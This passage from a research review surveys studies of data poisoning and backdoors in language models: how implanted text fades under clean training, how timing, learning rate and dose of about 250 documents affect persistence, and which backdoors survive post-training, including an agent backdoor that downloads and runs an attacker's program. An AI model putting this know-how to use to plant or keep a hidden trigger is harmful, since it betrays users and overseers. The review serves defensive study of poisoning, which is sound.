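Logarithmic forgetting also appears in the study of factual knowledge. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining early OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, from checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts could not have been in the earlier training data. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, at intervals of 100 steps, others appeared in ten different paraphrases, and a third group appeared only once.

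The team then tested the models on sentences from the passages and measured the log probability of the last few words. Inserting a passage raised this log probability within a few dozen steps, and then it began to fall. *Retainability* is the share of the gain that remains. If the gain is 2 at its peak and 0.8 some time later, retainability is 40%.

Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of training steps and found that it fell along a straight line over 1,500 steps of ordinary pretraining. They call this a power law, but the equation they fit is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in steps removes the same share of the original gain. Extending the line to zero gives the point at which the model should have lost the whole gain. The figures below are for the 7-billion-weight model and the exact wording of the passages.

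| Training condition | Share of the gain lost per tenfold increase in steps | Projected clean tokens until total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 25% | 105 billion |
| Paraphrased text, same checkpoint | 21% | 234 billion |
| Repeated text, checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens | 20% | 389 billion |
| Paraphrased text, same checkpoint | 18% | 1.15 trillion |
| Repeated text, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, batches one sixteenth the size | 31% | 2.8 billion |

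Word-for-word repetition produced a larger gain than paraphrase, but the model lost that gain faster, so the two ended at a similar level. The difference in speed was modest, and in the 1-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, the gain from paraphrase faded slightly faster.

A lower learning rate explains why the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens seems to forget more slowly than the younger ones. By that point, the rate had fallen to less than half its value at 500 billion tokens. When the team trained all the checkpoints at one constant rate, the advantage disappeared, and the loss per tenfold increase for repeated text was 29%, 30% and 35% from the youngest checkpoint to the oldest. How fast an implant fades should therefore depend more on the learning rate after it enters than on the age of the model.

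Batch size made an even larger difference. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, projected total loss came after 37 times fewer tokens. Much of this gap arises because the smaller batch takes sixteen times as many steps to get through the same text. Measured in steps, projected total loss came after about 11,000 instead of 25,000. The implant still faded faster per step, perhaps because gradients from small batches are noisier, although the team also reset the optimiser's state for these runs. Comparisons of persistence can therefore mislead if they report only tokens or only steps.

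These projections extend well past the data. The measurements covered 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and 105 billion tokens is 17 times as many. If the projections hold, though, an early implant would probably fade before pretraining ends. Olmo 3 trains on another three trillion tokens after the midpoint of its pretraining, more than any projection in the table, so a fact learned from ten exposures at that point should be gone by the end.

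*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same pattern of learning and then forgetting for single batches of training data, which the researchers swapped into a run of about 100,000 steps at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of the way through training. The model's loss on a batch kept falling for roughly 25 steps after it had trained on that batch, because the optimiser carries part of each update over into the following steps. The loss then rose slowly and continuously until it came close to that of a model that had never trained on the batch. The speed of forgetting probably depends on a combination of factors, including model size and batch size.

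### Text inserted in different quarters of a run

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, carried out complete pretraining runs rather than extrapolating. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on web text, into which they inserted book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies show how well a model predicts such material without having read it, so researchers can separate memory from general skill.

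Six of the models, all with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training, differ only in when the texts were inserted. One model received them in the first half of the run, one in the second half, and one in each of the four quarters. A full run takes 48,000 steps, so after an insertion in the first quarter the model trains for another 36,000 steps, or about 75 billion tokens, on data that doesn't contain the texts. That is more than twenty times the clean training in Souly and colleagues' shortest runs.

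The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end. The model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised them better than a model trained on them throughout the run. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps show that, for texts with 256 copies, memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they stopped, and then decayed in all four quarter-length runs. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in both of their measures, the probability the model gives to Wikipedia passages and how often it favours a sentence it was trained on over an unseen paraphrase. The paper reports these comparisons only as graphs, so the order of the runs is more certain than the rate of forgetting.

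The last quarter had its advantage despite a lower learning rate. The rate peaks at 4 × 10⁻⁴ early in the run and falls to 4 × 10⁻⁵. By the start of the last quarter it is down to about 1 × 10⁻⁴, so each late exposure moved the weights much less than an early one, but the absence of later training more than made up for this.

The outcome also fits Chang and colleagues' projections reasonably well. In their 1-billion-weight model, repeated text should vanish after 40 to 60 billion tokens, and Hubble's first-quarter texts had 75 billion tokens to fade. The comparison is rough because the Hubble models used batches half the size, a different learning rate and up to 256 copies instead of 10. Still, two experiments with different methods suggest that a small model loses memorised text within 100 billion tokens.

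Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who must train on sensitive text put it early in the run, so that the model later forgets it. For the same reason, an early position would be unattractive to an attacker. But a study of mid-training shows that this reasoning holds only if the learning rate stays high enough late in the run for the model to learn from the text there.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with 7,814 new documents added, most of them only once. The Allen Institute had published a run with the same data order, so the team could compare two models whose training data differed only in the added documents. They also paired each document with a similar one and flipped a coin to decide which to hold out. Documents added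 in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage, roughly 20,000 updates later. The true share is probably lower, because the saved checkpoints miss the actual peak.

Yet at the final checkpoint, the documents' effects depended only weakly on when the model had read them. The learning rate in this stage falls linearly to zero. Early documents had a large initial effect, but much of it faded, while late documents had a small effect with little time to fade. These differences nearly cancelled, so someone who looked only at the finished model would miss the forgetting. In Hubble, the rate never fell below a tenth of its peak, so late texts could still have a strong effect. Whether a late insertion has a stronger effect than an early one in the finished model therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule, even when forgetting is substantial in both cases.

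### If models forget, why did 250 documents suffice at every scale?

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues found almost no sign that a fixed amount of poison becomes less effective in a larger corpus, though forgetting of this kind ought to have that effect. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. To vary the amount of clean data independently of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

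Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus. With 250 or more, it worked at every model size, and at the end of training the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, four times the team's threshold for success. With 100, it failed at every size. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents at every size, especially in the runs with 500.

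Hubble seems to contradict this. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with the same number of copies of each, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when trained on the larger corpus on nearly every task, and they recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus to protect it. Both studies spread their insertions through the whole run, so the difference cannot be due to exposure ending early in only one of them.

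Part of the answer is that the two comparisons hold different things constant. In Hubble, the corpus grew fivefold and the model stayed the same size. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, model and corpus grew together, and larger models learn more from each example. Hubble's data show the size of this effect. One of its tests measures how reliably the model's loss separates passages it was trained on from passages it was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For passages from little-read books, the models trained on 500 billion tokens had these scores:

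| Copies in the corpus | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model needed only 16 copies to reach the result that the smaller one reached with 64. An eightfold increase in size made each copy about four times as effective, which could offset a good deal of dilution. Souly and colleagues consider the same possibility when they discuss earlier work on model size. They reason that if extra clean data does weaken the poison slightly, greater model size must offset the effect.

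In the table, the two studies also appear to cover different parts of the same curve. Dilution matters most when a text has appeared a moderate number of times and the memory is still forming. With 256 copies, even the small model separated the passages almost perfectly after 500 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues' successful attacks used 250 and 500 documents, in the range where Hubble's score has reached its ceiling. The parallel is loose, because separating passages by loss is easier than reciting them. But a perplexity rise of over 200 is also so far above the threshold that a mild weakening would go unnoticed. For a fixed model size, Souly and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold.

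Logarithmic forgetting suggests the same. If 250 documents are spread over the roughly 12 billion tokens of the 600-million-weight model, they arrive about 48 million tokens apart. Over the largest model's 260 billion tokens, they arrive about a billion tokens apart. On Chang and colleagues' figures for repeated text in a 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, a fact would lose about 17% of its gain over the shorter gap and about 50% over the longer one. Twenty-two times as much clean text therefore only triples the loss, and about half of each gain remains at the next exposure. Chang and colleagues estimate that the *learnability threshold*, the interval beyond which gains no longer accumulate, is tens or hundreds of times longer than a billion tokens.

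### One rule or many separate passages

The studies also differ in what the model learns. In Hubble, the model memorises each passage separately, and seeing one passage does nothing to refresh its memory of another. The 250 poisoned documents all contain different text but demonstrate one rule, so each document reinforces the others. The rule is also much simpler than a page of prose, since the model has to recognise one phrase and change the character of its output.

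In a small experiment in Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of biographies and test questions instead of exact copies. The 8-billion-weight model could still supply personal details about the people in the biographies. When a prompt gave only the person's name, it did so more accurately than a model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies that appeared many times. But paraphrasing the test questions did not help, and the models answered the original versions no better than chance. Varied examples can thus leave a more flexible memory than exact repetition, depending on the content.

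*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) suggests why individual passages need so many repetitions. The paper tracks memorised sequences through the training of the Pythia models and breaks down the changes in loss. For sequences with many duplicates, gradients from the rest of the training data opposed the memorisation and caused forgetting, so the model needed more copies to retain them. This conflict was weaker for rare sequences that the model still memorised. In terms of the earlier formula, *b* · *c* was negative for the first group. Clean web text should produce little gradient against a rule tied to a phrase it never contains, which would help explain why scattered poison resists dilution better than a passage from a novel.

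Clean data does counteract some implants. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested models that learn to prefer one named entity over another, without a trigger. In a model with 65 million weights, poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens raised the preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. At a given share of tokens, particularly the higher shares, the effect was roughly stable across model sizes. Share therefore seems a more natural measure of dose here than the number of poisoned documents, perhaps because ordinary text about the two entities keeps supplying competing evidence. The number of documents also isn't enough to predict the strength of every backdoor. When Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison for an agentic backdoor, at the same 0.1% dose, one produced a much weaker backdoor.

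Extra clean data can even strengthen an implant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of clean examples and examples that carried a hidden persona. Qwen3-8B, an open model, showed the persona at average rates of 39–61% when 2–15% of the examples were poisoned, but at most 4.9% when the share was 60% or more. This happened only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. When they were general instruction data, the model almost never showed the persona. The result comes from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples and may not hold in pretraining, but it suggests that the effect of dilution can depend on the kind of clean data as well as its proportion.

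### When the supply of poison stops

These results are consistent with the rapid loss of Hubble's first-quarter texts, because the near-constant number applies to scattered poison, which keeps reinforcing the backdoor until close to the end of the run. An implant from the middle of pretraining gets no such reinforcement. The experiments with the 72 models tested almost only the effect of clean text between poisoned documents, rather than after the last one.

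Souly and colleagues tested both scattered and early poison in one setting, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They taught Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When the poisoned examples were scattered at random, the number needed to reach a given ASR was almost the same whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The team then put all the poisoned examples first, together with the matching refusals, and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, ASR had fallen to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had learned from.

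## Is an implant easier to plant early or late?

A backdoor takes hold when the model learns to link the trigger to the target behaviour, and it lasts if that link survives later training. Researchers who test only the finished model can't separate the two, because a low ASR could mean that the model never learned the backdoor or that it learned it and then forgot it. To measure only whether the backdoor took hold, they have to test the model as soon as the poisoned data ends.

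The timing of an implant could affect how easily the model learns it, for two reasons. The learning rate changes during training, and earlier training may have left the model more or less able to learn something new. Researchers use the term *path dependence* when the result of training depends on the order of the data as well as its content.

### Does the age of the model matter?

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia checkpoints from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 on ten fully poisoned batches meant to make the models switch to German. All three first trained at the same low learning rate, so only the amount of earlier training varied. Each reached a high attack success rate after about four poisoned batches, across three random seeds. The oldest checkpoint was no harder to poison than the youngest, though it had trained on about 298 billion tokens, four times as many.

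Each checkpoint again needed roughly the same number of batches to reach a high attack success rate (ASR) when trained at its original learning rate. The results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint, which had the highest learning rate.

This test could have missed a modest effect of age. Four Pythia batches hold 4,096 poisoned samples, a very large dose, and the models learned the backdoor so quickly that a difference of less than one step would not have shown. In related runs, the team found that putting more poison in each batch raised the number of poisoned samples the model needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on the poison, however many poisoned samples each step contains. If so, four steps may be close to the minimum at any age. A dose barely large enough to implant the backdoor would be a better test. The experiment also leaves out the first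 quarter of pretraining, which the youngest checkpoint had already completed.

Research on ordinary facts did find that a model's age matters. According to *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), models near the end of pretraining draw on a narrower range of their stored knowledge than models from the middle, and are worse at learning new facts and retaining knowledge. Artificially widening that range tended to improve both learning and retention. The retention result agrees with Chang and colleagues' constant-rate runs, in which the oldest checkpoint forgot fastest.

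The results on learning may differ because a new fact is unfamiliar content, whereas Pythia had already seen German in its training data and only had to learn when to switch to it. Learning an implant with unfamiliar content might therefore depend more on the model's age, but the checkpoint test covered only the language switch.

### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

Souly and colleagues varied the order of the data more directly when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests. Each dataset held equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals, with harmless instructions making up the rest. They placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end or randomly throughout datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and reported the median of five runs.

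Poisoned examples worked best when shuffled throughout the training data. Placing them at the end was about as effective if there were around 100 or more. Placing them at the start was mostly ineffective, because later training on harmless instructions gradually removed the backdoor. The results so far reflect how well the backdoor lasted rather than how easily the model learned it.

Souly and colleagues report that a small dose of 20 poisoned examples was enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though a backdoor planted at the end has no later training to survive. The two runs used the same data and differed only in whether the harmless instructions came before or after the poison. The team infers that harmless fine-tuning makes the backdoor too hard to learn from 20 examples, but does not completely remove one already learned from 20. Another comparison supports this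 inference, because poison at the end needed fewer examples when the dataset was small and less harmless fine-tuning came before it. The team has no good explanation, but suggests that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

This claim seems to conflict with the same appendix's statement that poison at the start is mostly ineffective. They can both be true if "sufficient" means that 20 examples left a detectable backdoor rather than a reliable one. The team also tested fewer doses for the start and end positions than for shuffled poison, so the thresholds are approximate. The advantage of poisoning early can hold only when fine-tuning is fairly short, because enough clean examples afterwards remove the backdoor.

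The optimiser may explain part of the puzzle. With 32 examples in a batch, 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one step. If the team used Adam with its default settings, a gradient has only about a tenth of its total effect in its own step, and momentum spreads the rest over later steps. Poison in the last step or two would therefore lose most of its effect because training stops too soon. After poison at the start, later harmless steps would apply the rest of the update, as later steps did for single batches in *Train Once, Answer All*. But momentum doesn't explain why more harmless data beforehand raised the dose needed at the end, so the weights probably matter too.

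The path dependence in Llama is compatible with Pythia's flat result across insertion times. In Llama, the disadvantage of late poison had largely disappeared by 100 examples, and the Pythia test used about 4,000. The two experiments also differed in target behaviour, batch size and type of clean data.

### How the learning rate changes the dose

At a lower learning rate, each poisoned example moves the weights less, so planting a backdoor takes more of them. Souly and colleagues found this in Llama with several constant rates, and measured it most clearly in GPT-3.5-turbo. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers change the learning rate only through a multiplier. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and each training step used one. When they lowered the multiplier from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for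 an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90.

The dose therefore rose 4.5-fold while the rate fell 16-fold. If success depended only on the rate multiplied by the number of poisoned steps, the lower rate would have required 320 examples. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models, so it is unclear why fewer were enough. But the result shows that a low rate makes a backdoor harder to plant, not impossible.

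When the team lowered Llama's learning rate linearly during fine-tuning, poison shuffled into the data worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the end became ineffective.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Most effective | Most effective |
| End | Similarly effective with about 100 examples or more, but not with 20 | Ineffective |
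| Start | Mostly ineffective, though 20 examples reportedly sufficed | Mostly ineffective |

In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the 100 poisoned examples and their 100 refusals make up the last 2%. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over training, it averages only 1% of its starting value during that stretch. In a dataset of 1,000, the same 200 examples make up the last 20%, and the average is 10%.

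Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula that separates taking hold from lasting. They studied AdamW, the version of Adam that includes weight decay. Under AdamW, the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates made during training. The update at step *i* of a run with *T* steps has the coefficient

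*c*ᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ),

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of weight decay. The first factor, ηᵢλ, is how strongly the update enters. The remaining factors give the share of it that later weight decay leaves in place.

Suppose ηλ is 0.001 for most of a run and drops to 0.00001 for the last 3,000 steps. The last update before the drop keeps 97% of its initial weight, so its coefficient is 0.00097. The final update of the run has not decayed, but its coefficient is only 0.00001. An update made 3,000 steps before the drop starts at 0.001 but loses about 95% of that, which leaves about 0.00005. The best position in this example is therefore just before the drop, rather than at the start or end of the run.

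The formula doesn't account for old updates that may stop being useful as the other weights change, even if they remain in the model. Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a term that discounts early updates further. They checked the prediction by testing finished models on the batches they had trained on. In a run whose learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps, the model had the lowest loss on text from before the drop. They then trained ten models with 610 million weights, each with 5 billion tokens of code-rich data in a different tenth of the run. The model that did best on code had received the data where the retention curve was lowest.

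The learning rate schedule can even reverse whether early or late data works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that continued pretraining with a fixed budget of specialised data, mostly mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout, models learned the mathematics better if it came earlier, mixed with ordinary web text, but when the rate stayed constant, saving it all for the end worked better. Poison added late in Llama's training likewise worked at a constant rate and failed at a falling one.

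These studies used large amounts of ordinary data, so their numbers do not transfer to a few hundred poisoned documents. But they suggest that the ease of planting an implant may not change smoothly over a training pipeline. Because Olmo 3's rate jumps when mid-training begins, poisoned documents inserted just before the jump could give quite different results from those inserted just after it. Hu and colleagues list the effect of a mid-training stage on persistence as an open question.

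### Safety data that starts early or late

The closest full-length experiments on timing concern data that developers add openly to make models safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They kept the data sources and methods the same but introduced the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Before that point, the model trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. One version also labelled harmful text with a special marker. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

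The team measured how often each model produced harmful content with two methods of generating text. *Top-k sampling*, a standard method, picks each token at random from the most probable candidates (ten in this case). *SafeBeam* develops ten candidate responses in parallel and repeatedly discards the ones after which the model assigns the highest probability to the harmful-text marker. The table gives the start time that produced the safest model.

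| Test | Top-k sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| With added text optimised to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics test matters most here because it shows how well the safety training survived later training on unrelated data. Under top-k sampling, the best start was 20% according to the paper's text, but 0% or 20% according to the caption of its graph, so the two were probably close. Under SafeBeam, the earliest start was best. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, and the model that started at 0% had the most training on that link. A linear classifier also separated safe from harmful text most accurately when it used that model's internal representations.

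Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data, since the data continued to the end of pretraining in every run. The run that started at 0% included it throughout all 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for the run that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. This argument works well for the top-k sampling results, but with SafeBeam the model with the most safety data was usually also the safest, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. The error bars reflect repeated sampling, not repeated pretraining, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

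In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also varied when their 6.9-billion-weight models trained on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. Some models trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout pretraining and mid-training. Others trained on about 500 million tokens, either during mid-training only or in a short extra stage after it. The team then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

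Before post-training, documents added late had a larger effect than documents present throughout, with a tenth of the data. Among models whose other training text had been filtered to remove discussion of AI, the one without synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 31% of the time. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 4.2% when they appeared throughout, 2.3% when they appeared only in mid-training, and 2.8% when they appeared only in the extra stage. After post-training, the extra stage no longer had an advantage. Models that had seen the documents throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, slightly less than the 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the extra stage.

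The comparison varies the share of synthetic documents as well as the timing, from half of the data in the extra stage to about 1% in the other conditions. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once. Neither their study nor the one by Sam and colleagues used a trigger, so both are evidence about general tendencies rather than backdoors.

### Does training order leave a trace?

If order affects what a model learns, it may leave a mark inside the model even when its answers look the same. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found such a mark for invented names. They gave 16,000 famous people random aliases, split the people into six groups, and fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on questions and answers about one group after another.

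The team then asked the model about each alias and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The average activations of the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations, could tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in the probe's training data. When the team trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. A group's position therefore seems to reflect how recently the model was trained on it, rather than when that training first happened. Longer training on a group also moved it towards the recent end.

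The trace faded slowly. After another 30 passes over all six groups mixed together, which did not require the model to distinguish them, the probe still scored about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in activation size or model confidence could not fully explain the signal. In a version with two groups, the team trained the model to identify the stage each alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for aliases left out of that extra training. The trace was much weaker for individual training questions, whose stage probes identified with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed that signal entirely.

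This makes path dependence more plausible, since later training on the same data did not fully erase the effect of the original order. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether recent knowledge is easier to remove, or whether the trace affects what the model learns next. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights on harmless facts and did not study backdoors. A developer using such a probe to date a suspected backdoor would need both an input that activates the hidden behaviour and comparison examples from known points in training.

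## Do implants learned in pretraining survive clean post-training?

Several implants survive, but how well they do depends heavily on what they make the model do. Some backdoors learned in pretraining still work on almost every prompt after clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, while others work rarely or not at all. In the most detailed experiment, the backdoor had little visible effect until post-training began.

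### Four implants in small models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test. They pretrained models at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of the original OLMo models and 100 billion tokens of the same data, of which 0.1% was poison. The poison was chats between a user and an assistant, in formats other than the one the finished models would use. The team then turned the models into assistants with SFT and DPO, using clean examples of helpful answers and of safe replies to harmful requests.

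They tested four implants in separate models and called an implant persistent if it had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. An implant can meet this standard without working reliably.

| Implant | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Share of responses with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% | No clear pattern |
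| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Largest share of the prompt repeated in any of 10 responses | Persisted | Stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | Share of unsafe responses | No consistent difference from clean models | No clear pattern |
| Favouring a product or a false fact, without a trigger | Share of comparisons in which the model gives the favoured answer a higher probability | Consistent bias | No clear pattern |

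The gibberish backdoor was the most reliable, and without the trigger, models that had it produced no more gibberish than clean ones. Poisoning 0.01% of the pretraining data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1% at every model size, and 0.001%, or a million tokens in 100 billion, still had a clear effect. The team tested the other three implants only at 0.1%.

The prompt-repeating backdoor needs a different comparison, because even a clean model may reveal its prompt if a user asks cleverly. In the 604-million-weight model, the trigger extracted slightly less of the prompt than a handwritten request extracted from a clean model. In larger models the trigger extracted more, and the gap widened as the team sampled more responses.

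Only the backdoor for harmful requests failed. A safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe responses, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, which added backdoors to finished models. The trigger still changed the output, often making it incoherent, so post-training had removed the behaviour the attacker wanted but not every effect of the poisoned data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn this backdoor properly. The models were trained on about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. A model that struggles to answer harmful requests coherently can't do much harm even when a trigger makes it comply.

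The choice of safety data may also have mattered. The harmful requests in the poison came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with better and worse responses, and the clean safety training used the better responses from the same dataset. Post-training therefore taught the models to answer very similar requests safely, which directly opposes the target behaviour. It didn't train them as directly against producing gibberish or copying a prompt. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the models' weakness, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would keep such a backdoor.

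### The same backdoors in longer runs

*Train Once, Answer All* repeated two of these attacks in 2025 in a newer OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. The prompt-repeating poison made up 0.1% of the data and the gibberish poison 0.01%. Both backdoors worked, even though the same run contained nine other experiments, and the model behaved normally without the triggers. This confirms that scattered poison can implant these backdoors. But the researchers tested the model straight after pretraining, before any safety tuning, so the results don't show whether the backdoors survive post-training.

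In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale. They trained the Gaperon family of French and English models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The developers spread 25,600 poisoned examples for each phrase through pretraining, showing each example once. They then tested the models on 1,000 new documents.

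| Model size | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion weights | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion weights | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The larger models scored higher, and a higher share of poisoned data doesn't explain why. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the most tokens and so had the lowest share of the three, yet it scored well above the smallest model. These rates were measured on the pretrained models at the end of training, so they don't show how the backdoor changed from stage to stage or whether it survived in the Gaperon versions that went through SFT.

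A similar backdoor in another open family, Apertus, seems not to have worked. Its pretraining data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model respond in German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger in early tests. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, who wrote the paper, suspect that there was too little poisoned data. That would fit the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor but 100 were not.

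### Why a language switch might be hard to remove

Later studies of Gaperon suggest why clean training could leave such a backdoor in place. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text. At all three model sizes, the two sets shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor apparently uses the model's existing language circuits rather than separate ones.

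*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French backdoor through the 8-billion-weight model. Early layers combine the words of the trigger into one signal at the phrase's last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a simple French-English text classifier mostly labels as English. In the last layer, a feed-forward block turns it into a preference for French words. Corrupting the signal at the trigger's last token stopped the model from switching to French, but sometimes made its output nonsensical.

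Developers want the model to keep its French through post-training, so clean training is likely to maintain the part of the network that produces the target behaviour. Clean data also does little to correct the part that recognises the trigger. A language switch may therefore survive more easily than compliance with harmful requests, which safety training trains against. This is an inference from the model's structure, since none of the three Gaperon analyses followed the backdoor through SFT.

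The backdoor can be partly separated from the model's language ability. Antoun and colleagues broke the model's activations down into many narrower features and disabled some of them, which in the best case lowered the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. But many features that reliably detected the trigger had almost no effect when disabled, and the method needed examples containing the trigger, which ordinary post-training doesn't have.

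### A backdoor that appears during SFT

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through every stage of building an agent that issues commands on a computer. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The target behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

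All later training was clean. SFT used about 128,500 examples, split equally between command-line tasks and general instructions, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers. DPO used 9,369 pairs, each with a safer and a less safe response. RL then used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. The *rare string* is a sequence of characters that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. The *ordinary string* is any file path that contains a certain company's name, and such a path can appear in a user's own request.

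The table gives the ASR for models whose poison stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The main figure in each cell is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contains the command. The figure in brackets is the rate for a single response. All figures are averages over three models trained with different random seeds.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
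|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
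| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

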